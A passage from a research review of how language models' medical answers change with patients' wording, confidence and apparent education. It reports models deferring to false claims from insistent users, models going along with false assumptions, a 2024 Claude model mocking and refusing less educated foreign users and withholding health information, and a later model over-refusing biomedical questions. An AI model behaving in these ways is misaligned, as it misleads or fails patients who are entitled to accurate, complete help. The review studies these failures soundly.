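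The number of facts a model collected did not predict its accuracy well. Kimi-K2.5 obtained 14 percent of the available information and had the best accuracy, while HuatuoGPT, a medical model, obtained 37 percent and was right 36 percent of the time. Accuracy seems to depend on getting the few facts that distinguish one disease from another. On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians using the same interface averaged 48 percent accuracy, compared with 27 percent for five of the models, and needed about seven turns, compared with twelve for the models. The models could therefore have obtained the useful facts by asking the right questions.

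Mansouri and colleagues found losses of a similar size with seven open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. They gave each simulated patient two of six communication problems, such as poor memory, anxiety or low health literacy. Compared with ideal patients, accuracy fell by 15 to 25 points and conversations became 34 to 55 percent longer. Because each patient had two problems, the study can't isolate the effect of low literacy. The error analysis is more informative. In 38.2 percent of the failures, a patient used an everyday expression such as "sugar problems" and the model never asked what it meant. In another 43.6 percent, the patient's digressions led the model to pursue the wrong disease.

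### The newest models

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences between patients persist in models from late 2026. The study tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 medical cases averaging 27 facts each. A simulated patient knew these facts and revealed them in conversation. One version of the patient was well informed and volunteered information, while another was unfamiliar with medicine, private, short of time and unlikely to volunteer anything.

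On average, the share of the facts that the models obtained was 15.9 percentage points higher with the informed patient. Their coverage of a checklist of things a doctor should find out was 7.1 points higher, and all 20 models covered more of it with the informed patient. GPT-6 Astra's gap on the checklist was 9.5 points. In one case, the informed patient told Claude Opus 5.5 about examination findings, blood tests and an MRI scan that the other patient never mentioned, and the model covered 90 percent of the checklist, compared with 55 percent with the other patient.

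These gaps partly reflect how much each patient volunteered, because a model could get credit for information it had not asked for. The two patients also differ in four traits, and no two of the five patient types in the test differ in medical knowledge alone. Models might do just as badly with a well-informed patient who was guarded and in a hurry. Deng and colleagues also measured what the models found out, not whether they reached the right diagnosis, and the results of *MedRoundsQA* suggest that success at one does not always mean success at the other.

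Still, the patients had to answer direct questions when they knew the answer, so a more thorough interviewer could have closed much of the gap. The models seem to have responded more to what patients asked for than to what patients left out. In one case, GPT-6 Sol met every request from both patients, yet covered 69 percent of the checklist with the informed patient and 27 percent with the other. The second patient had asked it to focus on next steps, and someone who got its answer would probably have been quite happy with it.

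Tests of a model's manner may find smaller differences because its replies can be equally considerate to two patients even when it has gotten much less information from one of them. *Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (2025) compared simulated mental health patients who had basic health literacy with those who had advanced health literacy. Scores for patient-centered communication differed by 2.77 percent for OpenAI's o1 and 0.63 percent for DeepSeek R1.

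### Whether conversation is the cause

If Xia's explanation is right, the same model should be more sensitive to wording in an interview than when it reads the complete case. In the first experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, however, changes such as typos lowered diagnostic accuracy about as much in written cases as in conversations. This result doesn't fit the explanation well, but it is a weak test, because a typo rarely hides a fact the model needs, as a patient does by leaving out the name of a drug or the swelling in their legs.

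A better test could use the cases in *MedRoundsQA*, where Mohamed and colleagues varied the patient's education only in the interviews. The full case records could be rewritten in the same range of styles, with every fact kept, and given to the same models. If the difference of 7 to 8 points disappeared, it would come from facts that the models failed to obtain in the interviews. If most of it remained, the models would be misreading plain language even when they had all the facts.

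## False medical claims in clinical and everyday wording

In most experiments so far, clinical wording did at least as well as everyday wording. Clinical wording may be a disadvantage when the text contains a false medical claim, because a model may accept the claim because it sounds professional.

The main evidence is *Mapping LLM Susceptibility to Medical Misinformation Across Clinical Notes and Social Media*, which Omar, Sorin and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. It is separate from the study of patients' communication style that Xia discusses. The researchers gave false claims to 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and several medical models, in more than 3.4 million prompts. Their institution, Mount Sinai, gives smaller totals of nine models and more than a million prompts in its announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*

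### How the false claims reached the models

Some of the claims were in discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient goes home. Two physicians took real notes from a research database and added one invented recommendation to each, such as drinking cold milk to soothe the symptoms of bleeding from an inflamed esophagus. Other claims came from 140 forum posts containing health rumors, which physicians picked from more than 760. The researchers also used 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and checked.

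The neutral prompt asked models to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement.org. The models replied in a fixed, machine-readable format, so accepting a claim meant not flagging it. Patients rarely ask a chatbot to check a text for errors, as this prompt did.

With this prompt, the models accepted 46.1 percent of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9 percent of those in forum posts, according to Dennstädt's article *Medical False Statements* on the news site heise. Acceptance was also low for the clinical scenarios. The overall rate was nearly a third, close enough to the rate for discharge notes that notes probably made up more than half of the prompts.

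GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent of the false claims overall, while Gemma-3-4b accepted over 60 percent. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged more than 45 percent, and those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25 percent. Small models that few patients are likely to use therefore raise the averages across all models considerably. The medical model MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Even GPT-4o dates from 2024, so none of these percentages should be taken as an estimate for a chatbot of late 2026.

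### What happened when the claim came with an appeal

The researchers also presented each claim with ten kinds of fallacious argument. Most made the models less likely to accept the claim or had little effect. Saying that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, to about one claim in eight. One likely reason is that the models had to report fallacies as well as false claims, and an appeal to popularity is easy to recognize as a fallacy.

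Chatbots accepted false medical claims more often overall when told that a senior clinician with extensive experience had confirmed the claim, or that ignoring it could have serious medical consequences. Both appeals raised acceptance of claims in discharge notes but made no material difference in forum posts. The senior clinician's endorsement also raised acceptance in the clinical scenarios.

These comparisons are better evidence about wording than the gap between notes and posts, because the false claim stayed the same while the sentence introducing it changed. But they don't test register, because a senior clinician's endorsement is a reason to believe a claim even when the endorsement is in plain words.

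### Whether clinical wording is the cause

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, argues in the Mount Sinai announcement that, for these models, how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a 2026 viewpoint article, cites the study as documenting "clinical language shielding", in which medical terminology makes a false claim less likely to be questioned.

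The gap between 46.1 and 8.9 percent can't establish a bias towards clinical language, because the notes and posts contained different claims. Physicians invented the claims in the notes and found the others on forums, although Dennstädt describes the false information as "the same or similar". The invented claims included avoiding citrus before laboratory tests and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients, while the forum claims included one about rectal garlic. A model could reject the garlic claim more often because it is less plausible, regardless of wording. Training data may also have included many rebuttals of popular rumors, but it couldn't have included rebuttals of claims invented for the experiment.

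In a discharge note, the false recommendation was also one item in an otherwise genuine document, whereas the physicians had chosen the forum posts for their misinformation. A model may tend to flag forum posts as false regardless of what they claim. If so, it would also flag many true posts, and a low acceptance rate would partly reflect that tendency.

The shielding explanation does not fit well with the results for the clinical scenarios. Physicians wrote these scenarios, yet the models accepted few of the false claims in them. If a clinical style were enough to keep the models from rejecting a false claim, acceptance should have been high here too.

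A proper test would put the same false claim in a discharge note and a forum post, using both clinical and plain wording in each. The clinical wording could be "oral intake of cold milk for symptomatic relief" and the plain wording "drink cold milk if it hurts". If models respond to register, they should accept the clinical wording more often in both places. If they respond to the hospital source, they should accept both wordings more often in the note.

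Yun and colleagues ran the nearest existing test of wording alone, asking positive and negative questions in both technical and plain terms. If technical terms made models more deferential, leading questions that used them should have swayed the models more, but none of the eight models showed a clear sign of this. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, register made almost no difference to the diagnosis. However, neither the questions in the first study nor the patient records in the second contained a planted falsehood.

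Models may instead rely on whatever document they are given to work from. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mo and colleagues altered clinical trial evidence, replacing the real treatment with a nonsense word, a remedy for a different illness, an object with no medical use or a poison. The models accepted all four, and up to 80 percent of the answers about a poison did not indicate any problem. The setting was clinical each time, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of register either.

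### False assumptions in patients' own questions

Patients often build a false belief into a question about something else. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma. Her companions have told her that she will get no treatment because of the stage, and the family asks what to expect. Even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable, so a model that describes hospice care answers the question but leaves the family believing that nothing can be done.

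Zhu and colleagues collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models turn them into patients' questions. They kept questions whose false assumptions GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed to correct, and cancer physicians approved 585 of them. GPT-5 fully corrected the false assumption in 42.1 percent of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4 percent, Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0 percent and GPT-4o in 5.8 percent. All the models did badly when the patient assumed that no treatment was possible or that a side effect was inevitable.

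These rates are much lower than they would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose difficult ones. The comparison is also biased against GPT-4o, since about half of the questions in the original pool were included because it had failed them. The newer models' failures are still notable, because their answers were not used to select the questions.

*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using real Reddit posts. It selected posts where a doctor had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering the question as asked, and tested five models on 100 of them. It scored separately whether the model addressed a false assumption and whether it went along with one anyway.

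| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

GPT-5 must have done both in at least 61 of the 100 answers. In one example, a woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe asks how to take out a splinter. GPT-5 warns her not to remove it herself if the toe is red, then explains how to do so safely. A doctor would send her to be examined. Even when the researchers gave GPT-5 a list of the false assumptions, it went along with them in 60 percent of its answers, so failing to notice them is only part of the problem.

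GPT-5's scores of 88 percent here and 42.1 percent in the cancer test are compatible because Sambara and colleagues gave credit for addressing any one of several assumptions, while Zhu and colleagues required a full correction and used harder questions. But the 88 percent probably overstates GPT-5's performance. Physicians reviewed ten GPT-5 answers that contained a correction, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5 percent of the text, so a reader who finds medical text difficult could easily miss it.

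Neither study compared everyday with clinical wording. The Reddit posts are in patients' own words, and the cancer questions mix everyday language with terms such as "muscle-invasive bladder cancer". The studies show that models don't reliably catch false claims in everyday wording, but they don't show whether clinical wording would make this worse.

### Confidence and claimed authority

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, gave eight models exam questions along with a wrong opinion from other physicians. The opinion was either definite (they had "ruled out" the right answer) or hedged (it "might not be" right), and the physicians were described as either experienced or inexperienced. Definite wording misled the models most, and the physicians' experience also had an effect. GPT-4o was the most easily swayed,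 although it had done well at spotting false claims in the *Lancet* study. The ability to find an error when asked therefore seems to be different from the ability to resist a colleague's opinion.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran a larger experiment on five open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. They paired each of 500 health questions with a false claim and varied who the user professed to be and what evidence the user cited. The user made the false claim either with the first question or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claim.

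| User's role or evidence | Claim in the first question | Claim as a later challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Nurse | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Medical student | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| Physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |
| No source | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| One invented article | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Invented expert guidelines | 3.1% | 5.7% |

The models deferred more to people who claimed medical training, so a layperson was slightly safer. Citing invented sources made a false claim more persuasive in the first question but less persuasive in a later challenge. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model examines a citation more closely once it has given its own answer. They analyzed the written reasoning of two models and found that 24 percent of the sentences evaluated the user's claim and evidence when the invented sources came in a later challenge, compared with 18 percent when they came in the first question.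 For Qwen2.5-72B, however, citing one invented article raised the success rate of a later challenge from 7.9 to 12.6 percent.

Xu and colleagues found that in MIRA, citing a real authority in an honest question made answers slightly less complete in English but not in Chinese.

For newer consumer models, the best evidence comes from Manoranjan and colleagues, who tested nine models in October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model read a case written in the first person and ranked five diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, the models ended up adopting it in 32.1 percent of conversations on average. The rate was 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the disease was invented, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, GPT-5.6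 Luna did in 2.8 percent of conversations, and Gemma 3 27B did in half.

The most persuasive patient, who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors, convinced the models 43.0 percent of the time. But a patient who expressed mild doubt and named no disease got the models to change their leading diagnosis in 65.0 percent of conversations. Most of the cases were so hard that the first diagnosis was often wrong, so not every change was harmful. On the easier, exam-style cases, patients who insisted on a close but wrong diagnosis lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna by about 12 points each.

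None of these three experiments varied register. Lim and colleagues changed how certain an opinion sounded, Ping and colleagues kept the claim fixed but added a stated role and sources, and Manoranjan and colleagues changed how the patient argued. Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge that their cases contain clinical terms and details that a layperson would probably not provide. A person can be confident in any register, so a patient who says "I know it's my gallbladder" may put as much pressure on a model as one who says "cholecystitis".

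### Pasted notes and repeated rumors

Someone who pastes in a discharge note usually wants it explained. The models in the *Lancet* study missed nearly half of the planted errors even though the prompt asked them to look for errors, so models of that generation would probably miss more if asked only to explain the note. Putting the note into plain words first might not help, and could remove a drug name or dose that the model needs to spot a mistake. But most discharge advice is correct, and a chatbot that kept questioning it could also do harm. When Zhu and colleagues added a cautionary prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it corrected many more false assumptions (88 percent in their table, 80 percent in their text), but its accuracy on questions without one fell from 96 to 68 percent.

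A person who repeats a rumor in plain words is probably fairly safe if the rumor is well known and they ask whether it is true, but the risk is greater if they assume it is. In one of the cancer questions, a family has heard that better vaccination can help an uncle with liver cancer, and asks whether to prioritize his hepatitis B vaccine "to help his recovery". The vaccine prevents an infection that can lead to liver cancer, but it doesn't treat the cancer. Asking "Does the hepatitis B vaccine treat liver cancer?" would give the model a claim to check, in equally plain words. Zhu and colleagues didn't test that version, so how much it would help is unknown. A family that believes the rumor also has little reason to ask it that way.

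## Tone, reading level and assumptions about the asker

A patient may not understand a correct and complete answer, or may feel talked down to by it. Chatbots tend to write health answers well above the recommended reading level, whoever asks. It is harder to tell whether they also change their style and tone for people who sound uneducated, because most studies either never varied the question or told the model outright who was asking.

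### Reading level when nobody asks for plain language

*Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts Using Classical Linguistic Indices* (2026) reviews 140 studies of 21 chatbots. Most answers required a secondary or early university education, above the eighth-grade level often recommended for patients. Whittaker and Sun (2025), in *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions*, combined 86 tests from 42 studies, and the answers were easier than college level in only 10 of them.

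Whittaker and Sun also compared reading ease with scores on DISCERN, a 16-question checklist for the quality of health information. Higher-scoring answers tended to be harder to read. But quality accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in reading ease, and 20 tests of ChatGPT-4 showed no clear link, so a good answer doesn't have to be hard to read.

Doctors also write above the recommended level. In May 2025, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 questions from iCliniq, a website where people pay to ask a doctor. Two other studies tested newer models. *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots* used 20 questions about postpartum depression, and *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*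 collected 11 answers about a wrist injury from each of four chatbots. The table gives Flesch-Kincaid grades, as medians for the wrist injury study and means for the other two studies.

| Subject | Who wrote the answers | Reading grade level |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions | Physicians | 9.2 |
| Mixed questions | GPT-4o | 9.9 |
| Mixed questions | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.3 |
| Postpartum depression | ChatGPT-5 | 12.6 |
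| Postpartum depression | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8 |
| Postpartum depression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 |
| Postpartum depression | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.8 |
| Wrist injury | ChatGPT 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Wrist injury | Perplexity | 9.1 |
| Wrist injury | Copilot | 11.1 |
| Wrist injury | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.2 |

Every figure is above sixth grade, but the table is a poor guide to which model writes most simply. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the hardest to read on postpartum depression, whereas the review of 140 studies ranks two earlier DeepSeek models as the easiest of all. The grade also depends on the formula. ChatGPT 5.5 wrote at about an eighth-grade level by Flesch-Kincaid but at grade 11.4 by the Coleman-Liau index, which counts letters instead of syllables. The doctors' grade is uncertain too. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) puts physicians' answers from the same website at 12.5, which is 3.3 grades higher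 than Burns and colleagues found. That difference is bigger than the one they found between the doctors and either chatbot.

The clearest difference in that study was the length of the answers, which reading-grade formulas don't measure. Physicians' answers averaged 194 words, GPT-4o's 477 and Gemini's 889. Someone who reads slowly may give up on a long answer even if each sentence is manageable. But the physicians often replied with questions of their own, so their first answers may also have contained less information.

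Scherr (2026), in *AI conversation audit*, gave the same health questions to GPT-4o and two GPT-5.2 models, which makes it easier to compare generations. Scherr measured Flesch Reading Ease, on which higher scores mean easier text:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

GPT-4o's answers averaged 26.7 for readability, compared with 41.8 for GPT-5.2-chat and 42.8 for the paid GPT-5.2-thinking. The newer models' answers were easier to read, but their averages were still far below the recommended range of about 60 to 80. Scherr writes that none of the 1,320 answers reached that range, but the highest score in the data was 70.2, which is within it.

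In the study by Burns and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 45.8 on this scale, 19 points higher than in Scherr's study. Scherr's instructions required every answer to recommend three websites, and the formula may count a web address as a very long word. The type of question and the set-up can evidently matter as much as the model.

### Whether simple questions get simple answers

Few studies have measured the reading level of both the question and the answer. The abdominal surgery study and SPQA both suggested that models adapt only a little to the question's reading level. The review of 140 studies can't show how much models adapt, because too few of those studies reported their prompts in enough detail.

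*ChatGPT and low back pain* compared six types of prompt and found that the type affected how hard GPT-4's answers were to read. Only a direct request for fourth-grade text brought the answers within health literacy guidelines, and the other five types produced college-level answers. *Evaluating ChatGPT Responses on Atrial Fibrillation for Patient Education* suggests that ChatGPT somewhat adjusts the complexity of its answers to the input, but the answers in that study still averaged a reading level of grade 14.7.

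In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognize the level of a question. They had GPT-4o write two harder versions of 533 plain health questions, each requiring more medical knowledge than the original. Four open-weight models then had to sort the questions into the three levels. All four were poor at recognizing the hardest questions, and Llama 3.1 8B was also weak on the plain originals. This makes it less likely that these models deliberately adapt their answers to the level of the question. But a model might still answer simple wording more simply even if it cannot classify the question correctly, and Qiu and colleagues did not compare the answers to the three versions.

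Wording can also change the reading level in unhelpful ways. Scherr added a remark about a social media influencer to half of the questions, which lowered the reading ease of the answers by about 3.7 points, equivalent to roughly four more syllables per 100 words. Mentioning an influencer is unlikely to make the asker sound like a doctor, so the models weren't simply matching the expertise the question suggested.

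Models adapt much more when the prompt states the patient's education. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 a patient's age, sex, region of origin and education, and asked them to deliver a diagnosis as the patient's physician. Claude's responses averaged a grade 6.8 reading level for patients with a high school education or less and grade 12.1 for patients with a medical degree. GPT-4o's averages were 8.3 and 11.2.

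These differences are somewhat exaggerated because the least educated group included children. Of its 60 prompts, 12 were about patients aged 8 or 12, and both models' speeches were simplest for children. Even if Claude's speeches to the children had been at grade 0, its speeches to the adults in this group would have averaged grade 8.5, so Claude did adapt to education. The same extreme assumption would put GPT-4o's speeches to these adults at grade 10.4, leaving a gap of less than one grade.

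The study shows that a model can write more simply when told that the reader is less educated. A patient's wording is much weaker evidence of education, and the model may misinterpret it or not use it.

### Warmth and disclaimers

Burns and colleagues also labeled the emotion in each sentence. Almost every answer was mainly neutral, so it is more useful to compare the second most common emotion.

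| Feature of the answers | Physicians | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion was the second emotion | 57% | 80% | 51% |
| Fear was the second emotion | 10% | 11% | 33% |
| Answer said the chatbot was not a doctor or was not giving medical advice | n/a | 10% | 58% |

The "fear" category included ordinary safety warnings, such as a statement that putting bleach on the skin can be dangerous, so the label is slightly misleading. Gemini's higher figure may mean that it warned people more often, which could be useful. Burns and colleagues counted even a single-sentence disclaimer, so their disclaimer figures are consistent with MIRA's finding that models rarely bury an answer in disclaimers.

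Reading level and tone may be connected. In *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, a study of questions from young people with melanoma, answers that were easier to read tended to be rated more empathetic. Scherr found nearly the opposite across models, as GPT-5.2-thinking was the easiest to read and had the least positive tone. But Scherr measured tone with an automatic sentiment score, and a long answer could score lower just because it names more symptoms and risks.

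Yao and colleagues varied the asker's education, which none of these comparisons did. The speeches to less educated patients contained more affective empathy, meaning that the speaker shared the patient's feelings, while patients with medical degrees got a cooler, more formal tone. The children probably explain some of this difference too, and the two model judges agreed poorly, with a correlation below 0.5. The warmth scores also don't measure whether a patient would find the speech kind or patronizing.

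### Refusals and condescension

The most striking evidence of condescension comes from Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short invented biography of the user before each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and the 2024 version of Claude Opus.

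One biography described Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston who plays the violin. Another described Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars. A third described Alexei, from a Russian village, who wrote in broken English. Because these biographies differ in education, language and way of life all at once, the researchers also wrote pairs that differed in education but had nearly the same language and hobbies. The table shows accuracy on the science questions with those pairs.

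| Biography before the question | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 25.5 points when the Iranian user had little education, compared with 2.4 points for the American. GPT-4 hardly changed, although it lost two to three points with a different set of biographies of less educated users. Llama did worse with the highly educated American than with the less educated one, so its losses seem to come largely from having any biography in the prompt. The paper's conclusion that all three models underperform for less educated users is much better supported for Claude than for Llama.

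Refusals counted against accuracy, so they may account for part of Claude's loss. With the more vivid biographies, Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent with no biography. It refused only 3.0 percent of questions from less educated Americans, so low education alone did not raise the rate. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone, and Llama refused less than 2 percent of questions.

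The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 percent of Claude's replies to less educated users. The figure was below 1 percent for highly educated users and for the other models. Some of the mocking replies still contained the right answer, because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal whenever the model did not choose one of the options. One reply to Alexei gave the answer, a bar graph, in imitation broken English.

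Other answers withheld basic health information. When a less educated foreign user asked which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, Claude said the question had nothing to do with fishing or cars and suggested asking a doctor. It answered the same question for the other users.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. Patients rarely introduce themselves this way. More importantly, the experiment changes the description of the user but not the wording of the questions, so it can't show how chatbots answer when someone just asks in plain words.

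The models are also more than two years old. In MIRA, the four models from 2026 almost never evaded a question, but its prompts contained no biographies. However, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 declined many biomedical questions of a kind that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 had answered, including most of those in a test on rare diseases. That study did not vary who was asking. Adding Poole-Dayan and colleagues' biographies to its questions would show whether a current model still refuses some people more than others.

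### Evidence that models guess who is asking

A model may answer people who write differently in different ways because it infers what kind of person is writing and adjusts its answer to them. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this with 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They added the same health question to the end of each conversation, such as whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer yes or no, and the researchers compared the probability of each answer across groups of people. A doctor had confirmed that the right advice did not depend on demographic group.

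Llama 3 answered Black and White users significantly differently on just under half of the 102 medical questions. Both models were more likely to recommend care to most groups of non-White users than to White users, and less likely to recommend it to older people. But the average shifts were small. For ethnicity and gender, they were roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move a 50 percent chance of a "yes" by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers picked the version of each question on which the model was least certain, so the advice would probably change less for ordinary questions.

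Because the final question is fixed, nobody can get a different answer by asking for less. But the earlier conversations differ in subject as well as style. Some people may have said who they were, and many were discussing their values or a controversial topic. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so a model could have been responding to where they lived. Kearney and colleagues did not separate these cues, and their main findings concern ethnicity, gender and age rather than health literacy.

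Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for signs of the user's education inside a model, Llama 2 13B from 2023. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes text:

probability of an education level = σ(x · θ)

Here *x* is a list of 5,120 numbers from one layer of the model, θ is a list of weights that the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which a language model played a user with some schooling, a high school education or a college education. The best probe identified the user's education level correctly in 96 percent of the conversations held back for testing.

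GPT-4 could not reliably infer a user's education from the same conversations unless the user mentioned it. The probe may have detected subtle cues that GPT-4 missed, or learned how language models caricature people with little schooling. A trial with 19 real users couldn't settle this for education because all of them had degrees, so always guessing "college" would have been correct every time.

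The researchers then changed the numbers inside the model to see whether the answers would follow:

new x = x + N × v

The researchers used a second set of probes to push the model towards "college" or "some schooling" on 30 questions, and GPT-4 matched every pair of answers to the right levels. One person in the trial noticed that changing the education or social class setting made an answer much shorter. These results are good evidence that the internal signal can influence answers, but the researchers did not measure whether the answers lost important information.

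Two later studies found similar signals for other traits. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that three models inferred a user's gender and race from stereotyped cues, and that adjusting the models' internal state counteracted these inferences. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), an internal signal in five small models tracked how far slang and cultural references shifted their film recommendations. Film recommendations are supposed to depend on taste, so these shifts are much less worrying than a medical answer that leaves out a dose.

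### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that some plainly worded questions ask for less information, as some of MIRA's did. This can't account for the results of Kearney and colleagues or Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who kept the questions the same.

A model may also imitate a user's style without inferring anything about them. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) found that models adapt their sentence structure to the other speaker's. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared models' replies with human ones, partly by how many new words each reply introduced. On this measure, human replies scored 0.76 and Llama 3 8B's scored 0.73, so the model reused slightly more of the other person's words. Claude's broken English to Alexei looks like imitation too, though its remarks about his village show that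 it also used his biography.

A model imitating a question's plain vocabulary might well leave out the name of an enzyme, as in MIRA's caffeine example. Imitation explains less well why the answer about the glycemic index left out a cutoff, since a number is no harder to state in plain language.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the behavior comes from training. Developers train models on people's judgments of which answers are better, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. The training may also discourage models from answering people they might mislead. Because this explanation concerns the behavior's origin, it could be true alongside either guessing or imitation. Comparing versions of a model from before and after this training would test the explanation.

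*Do language models accommodate their users?* also compares basic models with versions tuned to follow instructions. The basic Llama 3 8B scored 0.68 for new words and the tuned version scored 0.73, so tuning made it repeat the user less. In that model at least, the tendency to imitate vocabulary seems to come from the original training on text. The comparison doesn't show whether tuning makes a model more likely to withhold information from people who sound uneducated.

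Varying the wording of a question separately from the stated identity of the asker would help to show why a model leaves out details. Suppose a model is asked in plain words which foods are slow to raise blood sugar, and it leaves out the cutoff that defines them. A researcher could then test the same wording with a added statement that the asker is a nurse. If the model left out the cutoff because it assumed the asker had little education, it should now include it. If it was only imitating the plain style, the asker's job should make little difference. The test isn't perfect, because a nurse might reasonably expect more technical detail.

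Another version of the question could ask, in plain words, for the exact number and why it matters. If the gap between answers to plain and clinical questions then closed, the original plain question had probably asked for too little. To check for imitation, a researcher could require every answer to follow the same format and style, and see whether facts were still missing.

The probes offer a more direct test. A researcher could run MIRA's paired questions through an open-weight model, check whether the plain version lowers the model's internal estimate of the asker's education, and then raise that estimate without changing the question. If the missing thresholds returned, the estimate would be at least part of the cause. But the probes might be detecting difficult language rather than an educated asker, and the change would then just make the answer more technical. The researcher would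 therefore need to check that the thresholds also returned when the model had to answer in plain words.

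## Evidence from real users

In most of the experiments so far, researchers or language models wrote or rewrote the messages. Real users decide what to mention, then have to understand the answer and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this whole process in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

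### The trial

Each participant read a medical scenario and imagined being the patient. The ten scenarios included gallstones, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and a common cold. The participant then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced the choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions, and a response counted as correct if it named at least one of them.

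The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024, with at most two from any one person.

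The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how often each model named a relevant condition in that test and in its conversations with participants. The last column shows how often it chose the right level of care when given the full scenario.

| Model | Relevant condition, from the full scenario | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right level of care, from the full scenario |
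|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Using one of these models instead of their usual sources made people worse at identifying what might be wrong. They named a relevant condition in at most 34.5 percent of their responses, while the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which puts its rate at up to about 48 percent. People with a chatbot were no better at deciding what to do, choosing the right level of care at most 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

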